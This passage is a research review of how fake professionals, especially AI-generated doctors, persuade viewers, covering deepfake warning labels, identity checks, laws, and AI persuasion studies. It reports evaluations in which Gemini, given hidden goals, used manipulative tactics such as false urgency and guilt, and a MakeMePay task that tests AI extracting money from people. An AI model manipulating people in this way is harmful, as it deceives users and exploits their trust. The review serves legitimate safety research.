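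Both results may be right, because recognising misinformation is a different task from recognising that AI made a video. The format may also matter. Readers may rely on a news article's stated source because the text gives few signs of who or what wrote it. In a video, viewers can examine the face and voice, which a title such as "doctor" doesn't change.

The GP result is the more worrying for anyone hoping to limit the damage. Telling people that a fake is fake should remove the advantage of a title if the title persuades only by making the fake look real, but part of that advantage may remain if the title works in some other way.

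### What a warning label changes

Clark and Lewandowsky provide the best estimate of how much a deepfake still influences people after a warning. The table shows the results of their second experiment with the bribery video, on the same scale from −3 to +3.

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10% |
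| Deepfake with no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake with a general reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62% |
| Deepfake with a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 | 47% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so about 37 percent of the effect remained. Calculated from the percentages in the last column, the figure is 48 percent. Both estimates are imprecise because only 34 people received the specific warning. A rough 95 percent interval for the 37 percent estimate is 10 to 65 percent.

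People who had seen either warning and agreed that the video was fake still gave an average guilt rating of 0.43, about 30 percent of the original effect, so disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain why some of the effect remained. In another of the team's experiments, a deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Of the people who had been warned, 56 percent still believed, based on the video, that she had eaten meat, compared with 88 percent of those who hadn't been warned.

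Many viewers seem to rely more on what they see in the video than on the warning. In the second bribery experiment, 28 of the 34 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. When asked why, 20 of them mentioned something about the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 12 mentioned the warning. A well-made fake doctor would give such viewers less reason to accept a warning.

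False warnings can also make real videos less persuasive. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a real video of the same confession, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The false label removed about a third of the real video's effect. A platform that wrongly flagged real doctors could likewise make their advice less persuasive.

People can remember labels well, at least for a short time. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or as a deepfake. They later correctly identified 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the real clips. Those who disliked Biden did better, possibly because they distrusted him and watched more closely. If so, people may remember labels less well when they trust the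 speaker, as many would trust a doctor. The memory test took place in the same session, so it did not measure how well people remember labels over the weeks in which a sleeper effect might develop.

The standard "AI-generated" label describes how something was made but doesn't mark it as false. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested such a label on a news article about a proposed policy, using a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. The label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy but didn't change support for it. Viewers might likewise rate a labelled video of an AI-generated doctor as less accurate and still want the treatment it promotes.

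Labels can also affect posts that don't have them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Some participants saw three of the six AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels reduced belief in the pictured events by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large.

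If those proportions held everywhere, labelling too few fakes could backfire. Suppose each labelled fake loses five units of apparent authenticity and each unlabelled fake gains one. Fakes would then seem more authentic on average whenever fewer than one in six had a label. In practice, the gain for unlabelled fakes would probably shrink as labels became rarer.

### How much influence is left

A simple formula combines detection with the effect of labels. Let *e* be the persuasion effect of a fake without a label, *d* the share of views that carry a label, and *r* the share of the effect that survives a label. The average effect is then:

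e[(1 − d) + dr]

In an invented example, a generic deepfake moves opinion by 4 points out of 100 and a fake doctor with the same script moves it by 6. A detector performs equally well on both, so 70 percent of the views of each carry a label (*d* = 0.7), and a label halves the effect (*r* = 0.5). The part in square brackets is then 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the generic deepfake keeps 2.6 points and the fake doctor 3.9. The fake doctor still has 50 percent more influence, a difference that the detector's score does not measure.

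Even if detectors improved enough for every view to carry a label, the fake doctor would still keep 3 points of its persuasive effect, more than the generic deepfake keeps when 70 percent of its views are labelled.

The share of views with a label can also be much lower than the share of fakes that a detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of fake doctors, but the labels appear only after half of the views. Then *d* is 0.4, and the fake doctor keeps 4.8 of the 6 points. TikTok acted on the menopause clip only after it had spread widely, so acting faster might have helped more than detecting fakes more accurately.

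The share that survives, *r*, may also differ between the two fakes. If people discount a fake doctor more heavily once they see a label, *r* might be 0.3 for the doctor and still 0.5 for the generic deepfake. The doctor would then keep about 3.1 points, compared with 2.6 for the generic deepfake. The doctor's advantage would disappear only if the doctor's *r* fell to about 0.19. If people instead discounted the doctor less and *r* was 0.7, the doctor would keep about 4.7 points.

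Spearing and colleagues' results imply an *r* of roughly 0.67 for the GP and 0.79 for the discredited socialite, so the warning removed a larger share of the GP's influence, but she still had more influence than the socialite. In the example, those values would leave the fake doctor with 4.6 points and the other speaker with 3.4. However, the socialite is a poor stand-in for an ordinary stranger.

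*r* depends on the message as well as the speaker. It was close to 1 for the policy arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested, which were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. A label should weaken a confession or a doctor's personal recommendation more, because its value as evidence depends on a real person having said it.

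### Checking the claimed identity

Platforms and viewers can also check the speaker's claimed identity. Some of these checks work for any false professional, but others work only for clones.

| Check | Cloned professional | Invented professional | Human impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence register | Can mislead, because the real doctor is listed | Works unless the name matches a real doctor's | Works unless the name matches a real doctor's |
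| Verified health account | Works if the platform links the licence to the account's owner | Works on the same condition | Works on the same condition |
| Likeness matching | Works if the platform has the real person's face or voice | Doesn't work | Rarely works |
| Search for linked accounts | Works if the same people run several accounts | Works on the same condition | Works on the same condition |

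*Licence registers* are official lists of qualified professionals, such as the General Medical Council's list of UK doctors. A viewer who can't find an invented doctor there has good reason to be suspicious. But a fake with a common name may match a real entry, and a real doctor who uses a pseudonym won't appear under it, as with the German doctor who sold books under a false name. Soldiers are harder to look up, and someone had to ask the Army to find out that it had no record of Jessica Foster.

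*Verified health accounts* save viewers from having to look up a licence themselves. A platform asks for the licence once, confirms that it belongs to the account's owner, and then displays a badge. Confirming ownership is essential. Meta's ordinary blue badge, which three of the invented Instagram doctors had, isn't meant to show whether an account's owner can practise medicine. Even a well-run scheme doesn't check whether an account's claims are true, and licensed doctors can also give bad advice. It could also disadvantage honest professionals who haven't applied or whose country has no searchable register.

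*Likeness matching* compares new videos with pictures or recordings of a real person. It could have found the clones of David Taylor-Robinson without anyone noticing them first. It can't identify an invented doctor, who has no original to match. Without a record of consent, it would flag even a hospital's authorised avatar. Complaints from the person shown also work only for clones.

Investigators *search for linked accounts* by checking for signs that the same people run many personas, such as shared product links or scripts. Full Fact and Maldita.es used this approach to find cloned and invented doctors. It works whether or not a video was made with AI, but it can miss a single account run by one person. A hospital with several official channels could also look like a network, so someone still has to check what the accounts are doing.

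### What the law covers

Laws about AI labels, medical titles and military claims cover different parts of the problem.

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. It also requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the labelling duties are scheduled to start in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's global annual revenue.

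The Commission defines deepfakes broadly enough that the disclosure duty covers invented doctors as well as clones of real ones. But the duty concerns only how the content was made, so a hospital's approved avatar and a fake doctor could carry the same label, while a human impostor filmed with an ordinary camera would need no AI label.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using words or titles that falsely imply a health-care licence, or that suggest a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Because the ban concerns the title and not a particular person's likeness, it can apply to an invented doctor. The law is better suited to a chatbot that calls itself a doctor than to an anonymous seller who uploads a finished video. It is also less clear whether a white coat without a title would break the law.

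Axios reported that Pennsylvania's medical board ordered a technology company to stop after one of its chatbots claimed to be a doctor licensed in the state, and that California was then considering an explicit ban on doctor deepfakes. The American Medical Association wants platforms to remove impersonations faster, which would mainly help doctors whose likeness someone has copied.

American law gives more protection to false claims about military honours. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving them. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and the court ruled that a statement does not lose constitutional free speech protection merely because it is false. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law that makes it a crime to lie about having certain medals in order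 to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

An account owner who uses an invented soldier's false story to take money from followers could be prosecuted for fraud. It would be much harder to punish someone whose invented soldier only expresses political opinions, even if viewers find the uniform persuasive.

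## How AI persuasion is tested and whether the tests include source identity

In three recent projects, AI companies, universities and government researchers tested AI persuasion on more than 90,000 people. They varied the model, its instructions, its style of argument and the humans it competed against. None of the projects randomly varied the speaker's claimed occupation, and all of them used text, so participants saw no face or white coat. The results therefore show how well AI argues, but not how much more persuasive it would be if it claimed a profession.

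### One message or a conversation

The simplest design is a survey experiment with one message. Researchers ask participants for their opinion, show some of them a text, and ask again. The experiment that attributed policy messages to an expert, an AI or nobody worked this way. Researchers can easily change only the source, because all readers can be given the same words. But readers can't ask questions or object, as they could with a chatbot.

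*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared single messages with live conversations. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41 percent) more than a 200-word message from the same model.

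The experiment randomly varied which model participants talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it had personal information about them, and which of eight strategies it followed. The most persuasive strategy, giving many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

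That interval is narrow enough that if the researchers had also told a random half of participants they were talking to a doctor, they could probably have detected an advantage of less than one point. Two of the eight strategies were loosely related to source identity. The researchers told the model to share personal experiences in one and to show that similar or important people agreed in the other, but they didn't give it an occupation in either.

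The finding about facts is harder to apply to a short video. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained about 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across the experiments' conditions. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the fake World Health Organization doctor who warned about cold water spoke for 38 seconds. A speaker can't present many facts in that time, so a title might matter more than it would in a long chat.

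### Contests with human persuaders

Another design compares AI with people who are trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first two, participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a human. The humans included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers measured the effect of each type of persuader against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

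| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

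These contests vary who writes the messages, which is different from varying who the reader thinks wrote them. A champion debater and an ordinary person differ in skill, preparation and pay, and they write different messages.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with humans. On average, the models were no more or less persuasive than the humans. The difference was 0.02 in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples, and was not statistically significant (*p* = .53).

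That average is a poor guide to current models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results also varied widely, and about 76 percent of the variation between estimates reflected something other than chance. Model type, format and subject together seemed to explain most of these differences, but an analysis with that many factors and only 12 estimates can easily produce a pattern that would not recur.

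Hölbling and colleagues recorded whether each study used a conversation, personalised its messages or dealt with health, but not who participants thought had written the text. Their near-zero average could therefore combine cases in which people knew they were reading AI-generated text with cases in which they didn't. It also can't show whether a claimed profession would have changed the result.

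### Tests of manipulation

Most of these experiments test whether AI can persuade people. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model will use harmful methods to persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a particular investment, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers gave it no instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read one-sided information cards instead.

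The researchers then used another AI model to count eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against another group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. But people who talked to the model with those instructions often changed their beliefs and behaviour no more than people who talked to it without them, so counting tactics is not a reliable way to predict persuasion.

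The list doesn't include false identities. If a model claimed to be a nurse and calmly recommended a useless pill, this count of manipulation might be zero. False credentials would be easy to add, but counting them would show only how often a model invents them. To find out whether they make a message more persuasive, researchers would have to assign them at random.

The health task came closest to what supplement sellers do. Participants talked to what they understood to be an AI health platform, then chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the product. The AI had less effect here than in finance or policy. When it wasn't instructed to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

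One possible reason is that the cards cited different sources. The health cards claimed to show focus-group reviews, the finance cards to summarise analysts' opinions, and the policy cards to summarise search results. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the focus-group reviews may have appealed to people more, so source identity may have affected the results by accident. The experiment can't confirm this, because the source always changed along with the subject.

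Other tests check only whether a model refuses to help. For example, a tester could ask it to write a sales script for a fake doctor. These tests help find weak safeguards, but they have no audience, so they can't show whether anybody would believe the doctor.

### Tasks with money at stake

People may change a survey answer more readily than they part with money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks in which an AI tried to influence a purchase or payment: asking for a charity donation, recommending a hotel, and trying to get money for no particular cause. OpenAI introduced the last task, MakeMePay, to test manipulative models.

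The researchers tested whether a tutorial on how language models work would make people harder to persuade. Participants who took it had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched a video about the history of AI. The researchers varied the tutorial and the task, but not the identity of the AI.

In the video group, people who agreed to pay the AI in MakeMePay offered $60.82 on average, although the study paid participants $12 an hour. Probably few of them would have handed over that much of their own money. Real donations, or a bonus that participants can keep, give a better idea of what people would do outside a study.

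Researchers could adapt MakeMePay to test professional personas by having the AI introduce itself as a nurse to half of the participants and give only a name to the others, then comparing how many in each group paid. The existing version can't isolate the effect of a claimed profession, even if the AI sometimes invents a job, because the conversations that mention a job may also differ in other ways.

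### Tests without human participants

One kind of test varies the source, but its audience is AI models. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six language models out of correct answers. In some versions, they added a note that presented the source as an authority or as a member of the model's own group.

The authority note made little difference on average. Across all six models and three sets of questions, the models resisted persuasion about 33 percent of the time with or without it. On medical questions, they resisted 18 percent of the time in both cases. But on general knowledge questions, the note reduced resistance from 45 to 32 percent in one Llama model and raised it from 9 to 27 percent in a Mistral model.

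If results differ this much between models, none of the models can safely replace human viewers. Another limitation is that the authority figure in this experiment was a supervisor, not a doctor. Simulated people can distort other measurements too. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often when Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with synthetic ones. Simulations are useful for checking scripts and finding software faults before an experiment, but researchers still need human participants to measure whether a title persuades.

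### What companies and governments assess

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological and other weapons. It dropped the category from the version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

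A safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it seemed reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before a model is released. A critic told the magazine that downgrading deception was a mistake as models became more persuasive.

OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set risk levels for manipulation, although it has for cyberattacks. It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness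 Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably follow. That wording fits a manipulative chatbot better than a video of a fake doctor, because the viewer never interacts with the model that made the video.

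The Gemini tests have the same limit. Akbulut and colleagues did not assess the use of AI to produce deceptive material for influence campaigns. They studied only text, but King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind plans to examine the role of audio, video and images next. A video test would still need a comparison speaker with no stated profession.

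Anthropic published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* in April 2024. Akbulut and colleagues cite it as an example of developers starting to mention manipulation and related risks publicly. A test of how persuasive a model's writing is would not measure the effect of a false medical title.

The British government's approach covers more of the problem, but in separate programmes. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "human influence" among six areas of risk. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the institute, describes findings from nearly 100,000 participants. In its work on criminal misuse, the institute also plans to test whether AI will generate audio, images or video for impersonation scams. Its tests in that area so far have used only text, and they check whether a model complies with a single request, not whether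 people believe the impersonation.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could therefore struggle to act against a persuasive fake doctor without evidence of what it led people to do.

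OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes some sense for fake professionals. A test before release can't reproduce every combination of script, face, platform and audience, while monitoring might reveal that somebody is producing hundreds of fake doctors. But monitoring can't show whether those doctors sell more than fake strangers would. OpenAI says its framework covers severe harm, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The South Korean distributor's sales of a few million dollars are far below that financial figure.

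### Weaknesses that matter for fake professionals

Jones and colleagues argue that research on AI persuasion has largely neglected the source, and that most studies use short, isolated conversations with an anonymous AI. Followers of a fake doctor, by contrast, may see the same face every day. In the team's experiments, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong AI only when they found out the correct answers. Someone who takes a useless supplement for a mild complaint may get better anyway and never find out that it didn't work.

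Participants in Google's finance and health tasks thought they were testing AI platforms. Everyone in the *Levers* experiments got a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI. These conditions resemble a labelled fake more than a hidden one. The results could underestimate how much an undetected fake doctor persuades, since people who discussed COVID conspiracy theories changed their minds more when they thought their partner was human.

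Participants in the Gemini study had to exchange at least five rounds of messages. In the *Levers* experiments, people could leave after two rounds and still keep their fee, but they averaged seven. Many were therefore willing to continue, but they had already signed up for a paid study. Such studies can't measure whether a doctor's white coat makes people stop scrolling.

Most tests measure opinions within minutes of the message. *Levers* recontacted some participants after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Older experiments on source credibility suggest that the advantage of a title such as "doctor" also fades, but it could fade faster or slower than the message's effect.

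Two of the 12 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, rather than from changes in their beliefs. In the experiment with AI presenters who debunked misinformation, people rated the presenters differently even though the presenters' effects on belief did not differ.

People who rate how much they agree with a claim, hear an argument and immediately rate their agreement again can guess what the researchers are studying, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. This can exaggerate the effect of a message compared with no message. It is less of a problem when comparing a doctor with a stranger, because both groups answer the same questions, but it could still bias the comparison if the doctor makes the study's purpose more obvious.

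In the *Levers* experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of people dropped out after being assigned to a condition. The rate seemed to differ somewhat between conditions, which can unbalance the groups, but the main findings held when the researchers assumed that the people who dropped out hadn't changed their minds.

Losing even a few participants can matter when the effect is small. Suppose 3.5 percent of participants shown a doctor leave because they distrust doctors, and they would have scored 20 points lower than those who stay. Leaving them out raises the group's average by 0.7 points, about a third of a two-point advantage. Fan and colleagues analysed 274 of their 313 recruits after excluding people who failed attention checks or exceeded limits on the interaction. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking attention before assignment and analysing everyone they assign.

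Researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them the truth afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz. The need to correct false claims limits which medical claims researchers can ethically test. A false claim about a cancer treatment would be more realistic than one about an imaginary sleep supplement, but experiments on deepfake warnings suggest that some people would still believe it after the debriefing. Warning participants in advance that a study involves deception, as Jones and colleagues did, is more honest but may make them suspicious of every speaker.

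### An experiment that would test the profession

A better experiment would vary both the speaker's stated profession and whether the speaker is real. The profession would match the video's subject, not match it, or go unstated. The speaker would be a real person, a synthetic person with no disclosure, or a synthetic person labeled as AI-generated. Combining these conditions makes nine groups, and a tenth group would watch an unrelated video.

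For health advice, the matching profession could be a doctor and the other an engineer. Engineers are a good choice in Britain because people trust them to tell the truth about as much as they trust doctors. If the doctor persuaded more, medical expertise would therefore be a more likely explanation than perceived honesty. Other scripts could cover electrical safety at home, where the engineer would have the relevant expertise, to test whether viewers respond to a match between profession and subject or just prefer doctors.

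| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed synthetic doctor and undisclosed synthetic stranger | Does the title make a hidden fake more persuasive? |
| Doctor and engineer giving the same health advice | Does relevant expertise matter, or will any respected job do? |
| The doctor's lead over the stranger when both are real and when both are synthetic | Does the title help synthetic speakers as much as real ones? |
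| Disclosed synthetic doctor and disclosed synthetic stranger | Does the title still help when viewers know that both are fake? |

The researchers could film actors reading each script, then, with the actors' consent, use AI to make synthetic versions of them. Each face would appear with and without each profession, so that an attractive or trustworthy-looking face would help every version equally. Clothing should change only with the profession, and the words should stay the same. The disclosure should state that the speaker is AI-generated and that no doctor or engineer has approved the advice.

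Researchers who used actors would have to give them false titles even in the real videos. They could instead film army doctors and truthfully introduce them as doctors, as officers or by name alone. This would also test whether a uniform makes medical advice more persuasive, though viewers might assume that an officer giving such advice had medical training.

The scripts should contain accurate but little-known advice, or harmless claims about a fictitious product. If the advice is accurate, researchers only have to correct the speaker's identity in the debriefing. Testing accurate advice can't fully replace testing false claims, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. But researchers could include some scripts that give almost no evidence, which would be closer to an advertisement that depends on the doctor's word.

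Participants should answer a broad survey several days before seeing the video, as Hovland and Weiss's students did, so that the study's purpose is less obvious. They could then see the video in an imitation social media feed, where they could scroll past it. The researchers should include those who scroll past in the main results, because part of a profession's effect may be to attract attention.

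The main measure would be how strongly participants believe the claim, from 0 to 100. Participants could also choose whether to spend part of a real bonus on a harmless product or keep the money. A second survey two to four weeks later would show whether any advantage for the doctor lasts. If participants are debriefed before that survey, it will measure whether the message still influences them after a correction. If they are debriefed afterwards, it will measure how long the original effect lasts, but an ethics committee would have to accept the delay.

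### How many people it would need

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers after accounting for their earlier opinions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

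Detecting a 2-point difference between a doctor and a stranger requires about 1,090 people per arm if the standard deviation is 16.65 points. That standard deviation is an assumption, but it is realistic, because the confidence interval for the "policy expert" label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 15.

Testing whether a title such as "doctor" helps synthetic speakers as much as real ones takes four groups, each with twice as many people as a two-group test would need to detect an effect of the same size. Detecting a two-point difference between the title's effect for synthetic speakers and its effect for real ones takes about 2,180 people per group, or roughly 8,700 in all.

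| Smallest effect to detect | Simple comparison, per arm | Interaction, per group | Interaction, all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,350 | 8,700 | 34,800 |
| 2 points | 1,090 | 2,180 | 8,700 |
| 3 points | 490 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 180 | 350 | 1,400 |

The interaction between a speaker's title and whether the speaker is real or synthetic may well be smaller than the effect of the title. If a medical title added two points for real speakers and one point for synthetic speakers, the interaction would be one point, and the experiment would need 34,800 people to detect it reliably.

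The later survey also needs more people because the advantage of credible sources may shrink over time. In the older laboratory studies, it fell to a little under 60 percent of its original size after about two weeks. If a two-point advantage fell to 1.2 points, the researchers would need about 3,020 people per group to come back. They could recruit extra people for the most important comparison instead of enlarging all nine groups.

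Adding participants can't make up for using too few faces. Suppose the title adds two points on average, but its effect varies between faces with a standard deviation of two points. With four faces, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 2/√4, or one point, however many people watch. Including the error from sampling 1,090 people per arm raises it to about 1.2 points, so an estimate of two points would not be statistically significant. With 16 faces, the combined error falls to about 0.9 points, and the same estimate would be significant. Using too few scripts causes the same problem.

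With 2,180 people in each of the nine groups and in the control group, the experiment would need about 21,800 participants, less than a third of the number in the *Levers* experiments.
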